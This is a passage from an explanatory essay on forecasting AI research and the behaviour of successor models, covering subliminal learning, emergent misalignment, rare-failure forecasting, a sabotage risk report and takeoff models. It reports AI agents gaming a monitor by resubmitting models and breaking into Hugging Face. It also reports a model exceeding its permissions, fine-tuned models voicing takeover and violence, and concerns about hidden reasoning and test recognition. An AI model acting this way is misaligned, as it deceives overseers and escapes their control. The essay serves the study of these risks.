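
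Wen and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 further on the 6,000 pairs and added a program that finds and summarises related papers. This system chose correctly in 77% of the test pairs. Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 and other leading models of the time scored about 52%. Wen and colleagues asked each question twice, with the two ideas in opposite orders, and marked a model wrong if its answers disagreed, so flipping a coin each time would have scored 25%. Their description of the 52% score as no better than random guessing is therefore a little harsh.

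They also recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. Groups of five voted on 45 pairs from topics they knew, and the majority was right on 22, or 48.9%. The best researchers on each topic, chosen with hindsight, were right 60% of the time. The system got 29 right, or 64.4%.

This result is weak evidence that experts have no research taste. The system's lead was seven pairs, and someone guessing at random would get at least 29 of the 45 right about 4% of the time. The experts also spent only about nine minutes on each pair, and would presumably think longer about a project of their own.

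To prevent the system from having seen the answers beforehand, every test pair includes at least one idea published after 1 June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ended, and the search program could retrieve only earlier papers. Wen and colleagues also checked for shortcuts. The system was about as accurate when the older idea had won as when the newer one had, and adding the name of a famous laboratory to the losing idea didn't cause the system to choose it. They then used a language model to suggest 289 other possible shortcuts, such as preferring the more specialised idea. Accuracy averaged 81.3% on pairs where the shortcut gave the right answer and 68.5% where it gave the wrong one. The system may use these shortcuts, but they can't account for most of its success.

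The cleanest test used unpublished ideas. In an earlier study, researchers had spent an average of over 100 hours implementing each of 35 ideas, half of them from an AI system. The forecasting system predicted whether each idea would beat an existing method, and was right on 21 of the 33 that didn't end in a tie. This is encouraging, but guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time.

A follow-up reached almost the same accuracy with a far smaller model. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. After training, their 8-billion-parameter model scored 77.1%, against 61.1% for GPT-5. The main test set covers the same years as the training set, so the model's pretraining data may have included some of the results. The researchers therefore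 also tested it on pairs from 2024 or later in other fields and on Wen and colleagues' test set, and report that the skill carried over to both.

Both studies draw on published work, which leaves out most of the ideas that failed. Predicting which of 50 untested proposals will work is a different problem, since most of them may have flaws that would keep them out of a conference.

### Predicting how much an idea will help

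A researcher who knows which idea will work best may still not know whether the gain is worth the effort. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested whether models could predict the score itself. AI systems proposed and carried out 288 changes to programs for eight small tasks, such as predicting taxi fares or identifying dog breeds. Five models predicted the new scores from the existing program, its score and the exact code change.

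Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best. Its predictions explained about half of the variation in the outcomes (R² = 0.49), and it got the direction of the change right 82% of the time. Under a simple statistical model, its top-ranked idea would beat the average idea on the list by about 70% as much as the best idea would. All five models underestimated large changes.

Bansal and colleagues asked for ideas that would lower the score as well as ideas that would raise it, and a mixed list is probably easier to sort than one of ideas all meant to help. They ran each idea only once, so noise may explain some of the models' failed predictions. But some failures were real surprises. GPT-6 Astra proposed a tenfold stronger penalty on large numbers in part of the dog-breed program, expecting this to lower the score. Opus 5.5 also predicted a clear drop, but the score rose substantially.

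When the models tried to improve a score, Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 88% of the time, Astra 62% and the Chinese model Kimi K3 52%. Karpathy's agent succeeded about 3% of the time in its longer autoresearch run. The gap between his agent and the other models is probably due less to research taste than to the starting point, because Bansal and colleagues began with middling programs that left plenty of room for improvement.

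*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures taste by how much computing time it saves. In its eight research tasks, the model being tested describes experiments in words and a separate AI coder runs them, so programming skill matters less. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do the same tasks with the same coder, and compared models with the best human attempt at each task. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. They estimate that the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

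Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether models could predict the scores of 1,173 of these experiments. Each model saw the task, the proposed experiment and the results of earlier experiments in the same attempt. They measured its error relative to how much scores had typically changed from one experiment to the next. Always guessing the previous score gave an error of 0.61. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21, because repeating an experiment gives a slightly different score. The best models are about halfway between these two numbers, and on the present trend they would close 90% of the gap around October 2030.

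Efficiency has improved much faster than score prediction, so taste must involve more than forecasting scores. A good researcher may choose an experiment because its outcome is hard to predict, and also has to interpret the result. Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed the records and found that the strongest human experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

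Results were weaker in *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), where six leading models proposed 415 experiments based on seven recent NLP papers, forecast which would succeed, and ranked them. Their top choices were more likely than random picks to be the experiments that AI auditors later valued most. But Kanke couldn't show that the rankings beat taking the experiment each model had listed first.

Forecasts can still be useful if they take little computation. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a small specialised model that predicts what will happen when a machine-learning program runs, using at most a thirteenth of the computing time of the larger models it was compared with. According to the paper, this makes it practical to screen many candidate programs. The model is worst at predicting which programs will run out of time.

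### Trying ideas instead of judging them

A system with mediocre taste can do well if it gets enough attempts. At a 2% success rate, 150 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. A system with only one attempt would need a 95% success rate to match that.

This matters for interpreting Anthropic's comparison of AI and human researchers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, such as deception and flattery. For each behaviour, five copies of Claude worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, reading the literature, proposing training methods and sharing their results. Each method was used to train a model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the model on several safety benchmarks and rejected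 it if its general abilities had dropped significantly.

Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety research spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten behaviours. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the AI researchers took an average of 6.4 hours to beat it. Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the AI chose its own direction, and found no difference in performance.

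Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. The AI's result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it partly reflects luck. In effect, the humans had to predict what would work while the AI could find out. (Some of the AI researchers understood the value of luck rather well. A monitor caught 39 of 1,601 attempts cheating, and 26 of those had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a better score.)

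The experiment shows that an AI can make faster progress than people without having better taste, provided that each trial takes few resources and can be scored. It also weakens the case for having humans pick the starting point, at least for problems like these.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested Opus 4.8 agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agents had six days, $3,000 of AI usage, and computing power for experiments. Open-ended research has no built-in score, so the researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers. They gave one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

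The agents had no trouble with the engineering. Their first hypotheses resembled the ones the human authors had started with, so the agents didn't lack plausible ideas. But they dropped these hypotheses after testing them on small or artificial datasets. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

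A small test can easily lead researchers to reject a good idea. Suppose an idea really raises a score by one point, and scores from repeated runs have a standard deviation of about one point. If a researcher runs the old and new methods once each, the new one will look worse about 24% of the time. Averaging four runs of each lowers this to about 8%. Someone who starts with their most ambitious idea and gives up after one bad result will tend to end up with a less ambitious one, which is roughly what happened here.

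Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures, but stronger models have come out since. They also say they don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended research and how much is improving a known score. Readers would need to know this to weigh their result against Anthropic's.

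On four of their tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, so models had to work out for themselves how to measure progress. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5 fell from 1.12 times the human standard to 0.54. This suggests that the score matters, although four tasks are too few to rule out chance.

### When the forecast is part of the research

Judging ideas is one of the five steps of research, so a system that predicts outcomes well is already doing part of the research. This makes progress harder to forecast from outside. Suppose a company runs 1,000 experiments a month and 2% succeed. An outsider predicts 20 improvements next month. If the company's AI gets better at predicting which experiments will work and the success rate rises to 10%, there will be 100.

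The effect can also compound. Every experiment leaves a record of what worked, and Wen and colleagues showed that training on such records produces a better judge of research ideas. A better judge leads to more improvements, some of which may go into the next judge. Sunehag describes a similar process within a single model, which could learn to simulate a tool internally and use the simulation to guide its calls to the tool or replace some of them.

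If 2% of runs succeed at the start, even perfect judgement could cut the number of runs by at most a factor of 50, because each success would still take one run. After that, the pace would depend on how quickly the system proposes good ideas and builds them in.

Generating millions of proposals and letting the forecaster pick may not get round this, because the rarer good ideas are, the more accurate the forecaster must be. Suppose one proposal in 100,000 is a breakthrough, and the forecaster approves every breakthrough but also 1% of the other proposals. Out of a million proposals, it will approve 10 breakthroughs and about 10,000 duds. So a forecaster good enough to improve an ordinary list of ideas may still be nearly useless for finding a breakthrough.

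Nor is it clear that today's tests say much about extraordinary ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn used a model to classify 540 of the AI systems' final submissions, and found none with a major component that was new to the literature. (There were none among the human experts' submissions either.)

### Experiments that only work at full size

Fifty runs of five minutes take about four hours, so a team with poor judgement can try every idea. Fifty runs of a month each, one after another, take more than four years, and cutting them to ten would save over three. Prediction is most useful for large experiments, but those leave the fewest records to learn from. The tasks in these studies were small. Bansal and colleagues stopped every run after 15 minutes, and Jaffe and Sherburn used a single chip.

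Researchers usually get round this by testing an idea on a small model first. That fails if the effect appears only at full size, or if an idea that helps a small model doesn't help a large one. Chen and colleagues expect this problem in their own field, because some harmful behaviour may appear only when an AI has been working on a task for days. They suggest training forecasters to choose which long experiments to run, but that training would itself require results from long experiments.

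A cheaper option is to start the large run and predict its final result from its early ones. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) compares ways of doing this, on a scale where assuming no further change scores 0. For ordinary training on text and the fine-tuning that follows it, a prediction model trained on past runs scored 0.68, while fitting a standard curve scored 0.44. For reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, the same prediction model scored −0.31, worse than assuming no change. This poor result matters because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train models to reason and act.

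Some research doesn't produce trustworthy results, even in large experiments. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI safety research includes many tasks that are hard to check, and that both people and AI agents could miss systematic errors in them. A forecaster trained on such research would learn to predict which ideas look successful, whether or not they work.

Forecasters can also go out of date. When Wen and colleagues gave the same training to GPT-3.5, which has a knowledge cutoff of September 2021, its accuracy rose only from 45% to 54%. They suspect the causes were weaker reasoning and too little information about recent research. A forecaster trained on one AI generation's experiments could predict the next generation's results poorly if that generation changes which ideas are worth trying.

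## Predicting how the next model will behave

A company that has forecast its next model's test scores still doesn't know how the model will act. Anthropic's *Predictability and Surprise*, a memo on a 2022 paper, explains that developers can't predict which new behaviours a larger model will show.

To predict a successor's behavioral tendencies before training it, a developer would need to know which traits it will pick up from the models that help build it, whether its training will create unintended traits, and how often it will do things too rare to turn up in tests. Since 2025, researchers have run experiments on each question.

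### Traits that pass from one model to the next

Developers often train a model on text that another model wrote. If the writer has an odd preference, one might expect that deleting every mention of it would stop it from spreading. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that the preference can spread anyway, and called the effect subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe how the experiment works:

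1. The researchers give a language model a standing instruction, such as "You love owls." This model is the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher to continue sequences of random numbers.
3. They throw away every answer that contains anything except numbers.
4. They train a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and compare it with a control student whose teacher had no such instruction.

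The student often takes on the teacher's preference. Cloud and colleagues found this with numbers, computer code and written reasoning, and misaligned behaviour spread in the same way. van der Weijden and colleagues found the same effect when they repeated the animal experiment on open models, and then tried other preferences. When the teacher's preference was for Donald Trump, its student mentioned him in about 78% of answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control student.

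Inspecting the training data might not have given any warning. A simple classifier trained to tell the two kinds of number sequence apart did little better than chance.

The results were also hard to predict from the design. The Chinese model Qwen showed a large effect, Google's Gemma a smaller one, and the French model Ministral almost none. Some Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's favourite animal, for example when it was the elephant, dog or tiger. The researchers expected the effect to weaken when teachers could use only single digits, since that leaves less room for a hidden signal, but it got stronger. In tests with 30 colours, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student may take on a trait related to the teacher's rather than the same one, which a test for only the teacher's trait would miss.

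Part of the variation may come from the training method. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's own parameters unchanged. In their experiments the effect was strongest for add-ons of medium size, and it disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the text given to a model before each conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in its training and in 13% without it, compared with 9% for the original model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers another explanation, in which the student learns to copy a constant shift in the teacher's internal activity.

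If Nief and colleagues are right, hidden signals are less of a risk for a company that trains all of a model's parameters. Its models could still copy any trait that is plainly visible in the text.

### A chain of ten generations

Most of these experiments stop after one step, but a self-improving AI would repeat the step many times. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, fine-tuned a teacher to prefer owls and trained a student on numbers the teacher wrote. That student then wrote numbers to train the next student, and the chain continued for ten generations. Every student started as a fresh copy of the same original model. They ran three such chains. When asked to choose an animal, the teachers mentioned owls in every answer, the first students in 56% and the tenth generation in 21%. The original model never mentioned them in 300 answers.

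The researchers also looked for the trait inside the models. They recorded how owl training had shifted the teachers' internal activity, then measured how far each student had shifted in the same direction. After the first step, this measure fell slowly and closely followed a simple curve. When fitted to the first seven generations, the curve predicted 0.589, 0.582 and 0.575 of the teacher's shift for the next three. The measured values were 0.587, 0.583 and 0.575. Few forecasts about AI are that accurate, but the researchers presumably chose the curve after seeing all ten generations.

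People would rather forecast behaviour than the internal shift, but behaviour was much noisier and could vanish while the shift remained. When Vo and colleagues removed the system prompt, the tenth-generation students didn't mention owls once in 180 answers, but their internal activity was still shifted towards the teachers' on every question. Adding a student's shift to the original model, also without the system prompt, made it mention owls in 19% of its answers. A developer who looked only at the students' 180 answers would have concluded that the trait was gone.

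It was also hard to tell beforehand which chains would carry the trait. Eight teachers, trained identically apart from the random seed, all mentioned owls in every answer, but the share of their number sequences that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. In a separate chain, whose teacher mostly answered in words, almost nothing passed and the trait died out. Vo and colleagues chose two of their three successful chains because so much of their output had passed the filter, so the rates above may not be typical.

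A real successor may differ from its predecessor much more than these students did. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, a trait passed on only if teacher and student shared a starting model or behaved very similarly. But later work cited by Vo and colleagues suggests that ordinary text can carry traits between different kinds of model. Vo and colleagues also describe a study by Roe and colleagues that followed seven traits through repeated fine-tuning. The traits mostly faded or held steady, and in the rare runs where one grew stronger, the model's writing got worse. This is a mildly encouraging sign that small quirks won't keep growing.

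### Traits that nobody intended

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered a more alarming change by accident in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming answers that contained security holes and didn't tell the user about them. The model then gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it said it wanted to take over the world and was willing to kill people. Training on secure code didn't produce this effect, which the researchers called emergent misalignment.

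How often it happens depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original rate of 20% came from eight questions the original researchers had picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions they had registered beforehand, the rate was 6%.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They fine-tuned each open model on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, then had both versions complete 240 unfinished sentences. Another AI scored the completions. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 continued with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but after training on insecure code it described making the person beg for their life at gunpoint and then shooting them.

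GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the 12 open models did so in both of their training runs. Each of those two had more than 200 billion parameters. This is a problem for forecasting behaviour from small models, the way OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss. A developer who had trained only the smaller models on insecure code would have seen an inconsistent effect at most, and might have expected the large ones to stay aligned.

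Model size doesn't fully explain emergent misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, produced it in models with 14 to 32 billion parameters by training them on bad medical, financial and sports advice as well as code. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment fell after insecure-code training in all four model families it tested, including GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters.

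The misalignment tends to appear late in training. Schreiber and Goldstein found it in seven runs of open models. In five of these, they could have avoided it by stopping early, after the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task. Other repairs may be less dependable. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study in which three repairs made misalignment less frequent, but particular triggers still produced it, and some of these were harmless prompts.

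### Whether anyone could have seen it coming

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is predictable before fine-tuning starts. They ran the original model on the training examples and on 822 test prompts, and recorded its internal activity. They measured how far the activity for each test prompt was from the average for the training examples. After fine-tuning, another AI scored how evil the model's answers were. Answers tended to be more evil when the prompt was closer to the training examples, and the correlation between distance and evil score averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, similarly report that they could use internal activity from before fine-tuning to predict detailed alignment scores afterwards.

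Developers would want this kind of forecast, but the correlation overstates how accurate it is. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes a lot of noise, and reported the result from the model layer that performed best. The method predicts which prompts will bring out the worst answers, but not whether a given set of training data will cause misalignment. Someone must also already suspect that a model could become evil to test for that trait.

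Researchers also disagree about the cause. One popular explanation is that bad training data makes the model adopt an evil persona. Li and colleagues object that models instructed to play an evil character misbehave regardless of how far a prompt is from any training data, so playing such a character can't be the same thing as the misalignment caused by bad data. They also found that rewriting the examples in another format, such as turning medical advice into code with the same content, reduced misalignment by about half on average.

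Their other finding is a problem for reusing safety tools from one generation to the next. Earlier researchers had proposed that misaligned models share a direction in their internal activity, which developers could remove. When Li and colleagues took this direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from the same kind of model trained on bad medical advice, the second model became more misaligned.

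### Behaviour too rare for tests

Suppose a developer asks a finished model 900 test questions and gets no harmful answers. The true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as one in 300 (the usual 95% confidence limit), or about 300 in 90,000 questions.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information out of such a test. For each question, they measure the probability that the model would give a harmful answer, even if it didn't give one. They can calculate this from the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of a particular answer. They found that the highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of questions:

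−ln(p) = c × n^(−k)

Here p is the probability of a harmful answer to the riskiest of n questions, and c and k are constants fitted to the ten riskiest questions in the test. OpenAI's formula for GPT-4's pass rates has the same form, with computing power in place of the number of questions.

For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. Each tenfold increase in questions then multiplies −ln(p) by two thirds, which gives the following forecasts:

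| Number of questions | Chance of a harmful answer to the riskiest one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 (forecast) |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions designed to get instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated up to 100,000 questions for each substance and made forecasts from a small sample. When they used 900 questions to forecast how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sample sizes, the method underestimated the risk about a third of the time, while a simpler statistical method did so 72% of the time.

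They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different system prompts and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points on questions where no prompt in the small sample had made the bad choice likely, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. A model may also act differently when doing real work with real tools than it does in a multiple-choice test.

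A forum post, *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, estimates how often a small Qwen model fails in rare ways by mixing it with another version of itself. One reader warned that the estimate could be badly wrong when a behaviour takes many forms. For example, if the other version's most common insult is "numbskull" and the original's is "buffoon", the method could greatly underestimate how often the original insults people.

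Jones and colleagues assume that later questions come from the same source as the test questions. But real attackers change their approach when one fails, and users find new uses for a model. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face worked together, so testing one agent at a time would have measured their behavior in a different situation.

The method also needs a finished model, so it can help a developer decide whether to release that model, but it can't predict before training how the successor will behave.

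### Asking the model about itself

If models could predict their own behaviour, developers could ask them what they would do instead of sampling thousands of answers. In work on introspection, Zhang and colleagues show that a program can in principle simulate itself completely. They build on the quine, a program that prints its own source code. Their program has one part that carries out the computation and another that stores a description of the whole program, so it can reconstruct itself and run the copy in a simulated computer.

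Today's language models can't do this. Zhang and colleagues reviewed the experiments and concluded that current models have only "quasi-introspection". They can monitor themselves to some extent, but there is no evidence that they have full access to their own workings. Proposed reasons include limited depth of computation and the one-way flow of information through the network. The paper also cites research in which models without outside feedback couldn't correct their own reasoning and often made it worse.

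A model's answer about itself may also hold only in the setting where it was asked. Vo and colleagues' tenth-generation students sometimes chose owls with the system prompt, but chose other animals without it. Even a perfectly accurate answer would describe the current model's parameters, and its successor will have different ones.

### A safety argument for models that didn't exist yet

Anthropic's Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, for example by poisoning the training data of later models. It made the same claim about future models within a stated scope. Anthropic gave three general reasons. Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across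 conversations.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low for Opus 4 and the other models covered. METR was less satisfied with some of the reasoning about Opus 4. It thought the model might have learned to leave misaligned thoughts out of its written reasoning, and to recognise tests without saying so. Anthropic had at first told METR that training had put only negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic found that the pressure might not have been negligible. A developer can easily make similar mistakes about a model it is still planning.

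The claim about future models applies to a new model only if that model resembles the old ones in the relevant ways, and somebody has to examine it to find out. METR accepted that Opus 4.1 was within the claim's scope partly because of confidential information about how it differed from Opus 4.

An argument that rests partly on a model's weaknesses also stops working as models improve. On Epoch's index, Claude Fable 5 scored 12.5 points higher than Claude Opus 4.5, which was newer than the models in the report. By Epoch's rule of thumb, that gap corresponds to tasks more than five times as long. Anthropic can't defend a model that works reliably for hours by pointing out that Opus 4 made mistakes after tens of minutes. METR recommended better ways to estimate the upper limit of what models can do on tasks that take tens or hundreds of hours. It also asked Anthropic to make more predictions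 about model performance, so that surprises would be easier to notice.

OpenAI discovered a problem with GPT-6.1 Astra only after building it. The company had planned a public release for October 2026, but in late September Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the release after internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within its permissions. People already knew this kind of failure was possible, since OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. But OpenAI would hardly have planned an October release if it had expected this model to fail.

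### Conitzer's three levels

People could at least recognise all of these problems once they saw them. In Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer questions whether that will continue. In October 2026 he joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. The suggestions ranged from fixing security holes to making sure that the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. He concluded that the participants had very different outcomes in mind. The process might fizzle out, but if it takes off, he distinguishes three levels:

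- The AI is a much stronger version of today's. It hacks systems and proves theorems far more easily, but affects the physical world only through the kinds of connection that already exist.
- The AI acts in the physical world by itself, perhaps by running robot factories and building new ones, but it still reasons in terms that people can understand.
- The AI understands the world in a fundamentally different way, and people can't follow what it is doing. Asking for their opinion would be like asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey.

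Conitzer doesn't say which level to expect. He argues that nobody has a clear framework for deciding, and he isn't sure that anybody has thought much about what the answer would depend on. He notes that Anthropic's essay on the subject seems to predict something short of the third level, because it says that elections and long-term drug studies will still take as long as they do now. Yudkowsky and Soares's story of an AI takeover has hints of the third level, since the AI in the story comes to think in something like a different language.

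How developers can test the AI depends on its level. If it is a stronger version of today's AI, they need harder tests but know roughly what to test for. If it runs factories, tests on a computer will miss much of what it does, though people can still read its plans. If it uses concepts people can't understand, people can't grade its tests, because they can't tell a good decision from a bad one.

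A more optimistic view is that developers don't need to know the level in advance, because successive models resemble each other. A developer can test each model, compare it with the last and stop if something looks wrong. METR used partly this reasoning when it was reassured by experience with models before Opus 4. Traits also faded slowly in Vo and colleagues' chains, which fits this view.

Emergent misalignment is the best evidence against predicting a model's behavior from its resemblance to an earlier model. In one of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, DeepSeek-V3.1 was still aligned after 8 training steps on insecure code and clearly misaligned by the end of the 40-step run. The two versions came from the same original model and the same data, and differed by 32 steps of a kind of training that takes little compute.

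Small changes can also add up. Suppose each successor behaves like its predecessor in 99% of situations, and the changes are independent. After 50 generations, behaviour would have stayed the same throughout in only about 60% of situations. Comparing each model with the first one, as well as with its predecessor, would reveal this drift if the tests cover the situations in which behaviour has changed.

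Testing also takes time. METR started its official review of the sabotage report on 20 August 2025 and published the review almost ten weeks later, on 28 October. If a new generation arrived every month, two more would exist by the time such a review came out. Conitzer expects a fast process would make it hard to keep people involved, even if the AI tried to help them. Some researchers would hand the safety work to AI as well. He replies that people would still have to align that AI, and he doubts they could do it well without understanding the scenarios they are worried about.

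He also isn't sure that anyone clearly anticipated several safety failures of the past two years, such as the exact nature of the hacking incidents, or reasoning models that talk themselves out of their safety training. An optimist can reply that people did find these problems, and found one in GPT-6.1 Astra before its release. Finding problems after they arise is good enough if a model can't do much damage before testing ends, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

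## Forecasting the speed of takeoff without knowing the inventions

The speed of takeoff determines how long developers have to test an AI system before the next one arrives. Takeoff models forecast this speed without specifying any inventions. They treat research as a kind of production, in which a given amount of work yields a given amount of progress, and calculate how fast progress becomes when AI does the work.

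Machines that can design better machines would not necessarily cause an intelligence explosion, although I. J. Good thought one would "unquestionably" follow. The blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy gives a counterexample. Suppose a machine's intelligence rises at a rate proportional to its logarithm. The machine keeps getting better at improving itself, but its intelligence at time T grows roughly like T × log(T), only slightly faster than linear growth. Whether self-improvement leads to an explosion therefore depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

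### The simplest model

Software efficiency is the amount of AI work that a fixed set of chips can do. Call it A, and let E be cumulative research effort, meaning all the research that anyone has done on the software so far. The simplest model makes two assumptions:

1. A is proportional to E^r. The exponent r is the returns to research, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of E.
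2. AI systems do all the research on a fixed set of chips, so the amount of research they do in a month is proportional to A.

To double A, the AI systems have to multiply E by 2^(1/r). The next doubling starts from a total that is 2^(1/r) times as large, so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research. But the AI systems now get through twice as much research in a month. Each doubling therefore takes

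2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the model gives these results:

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Total for ten doublings | Total for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 28.5 months | 148 months | No finite total |
| 1 | The same | 6 months | 60 months | No finite total |
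| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 2.1 months | 38 months | 55 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 8 days | 19.8 months | 20.5 months |

The last column is finite when r is above 1 because each doubling is then shorter than the one before by a fixed proportion, and the total time comes to 6 ÷ (1 − 2^(1/r − 1)) months. Real software cannot become infinitely efficient, so these dates show only that the model must break down by then.

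A low r doesn't rule out a fast start. If full automation increased the amount of research tenfold overnight, the first doubling would take 0.6 months instead of six. With r = 0.8, the doubling time would return to six months only after about 13 doublings, or roughly 28 months. The old pace would have produced fewer than five doublings in that time. The size of the AI workforce determines how fast takeoff starts, and r determines whether it then speeds up or slows down.

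The model leaves out a great deal, including that researchers need chips for experiments as well as for running AI workers, that each new AI model takes time to train, that people will do part of the research until AI can do all of it, and that companies will keep buying chips. It also assumes that r never changes, and it treats software that does the same work at half the cost as a workforce twice as large, though possibly neither can solve a harder problem.

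### Estimating r from human research

While people do the research, forecasters can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If both triple every year, each doubling of effort brings one doubling of efficiency, so r is 1. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use this value for their rough calculation. They also list other estimates of efficiency growth, some of them only for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. If research effort triples every year, the estimates imply very different values of r:

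| Yearly growth in efficiency | What the estimate covers | r | Each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining, small models | 0.37 | 3.3 times as long |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining, the largest models | 0.83 | 15% longer |
| 3-fold | Pretraining, an earlier estimate | 1.00 | The same |
| 3.5-fold | The whole training process | 1.14 | 8% shorter |
| 10-fold | The whole training process, a 2026 estimate | 2.10 | 30% shorter |

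The range runs from a quick fizzle to an explosion, and all of it comes from disagreement about the past.

Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reaches a similar conclusion using a more detailed model. It separates efficiency gains from capability gains, where capability gains let AI do a larger share of research tasks. If chips and human labour stay fixed, an explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough, and neither can make up for the other. Tadepalli estimates that capability progress is probably fast enough, while efficiency progress is borderline. An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than everything else he varied combined.

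Forethought, a research organisation, is more confident in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which asks what would happen if AI took over all AI research while the stock of chips stayed the same. It started from an estimate that the training efficiency of language models had doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. This is probably too slow, because it ignores improvements made after pretraining. The cost of running a model of given quality had halved about every 3.6 months, which is probably too fast, because cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins contributed. Forethought chose a doubling time between the two, about six months. At that rate efficiency quadruples each year, so research effort would have to more than quadruple every year for r to be below 1. Forethought thinks that efficiency has probably outpaced the growth in researchers,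 and that progress would therefore accelerate after full automation.

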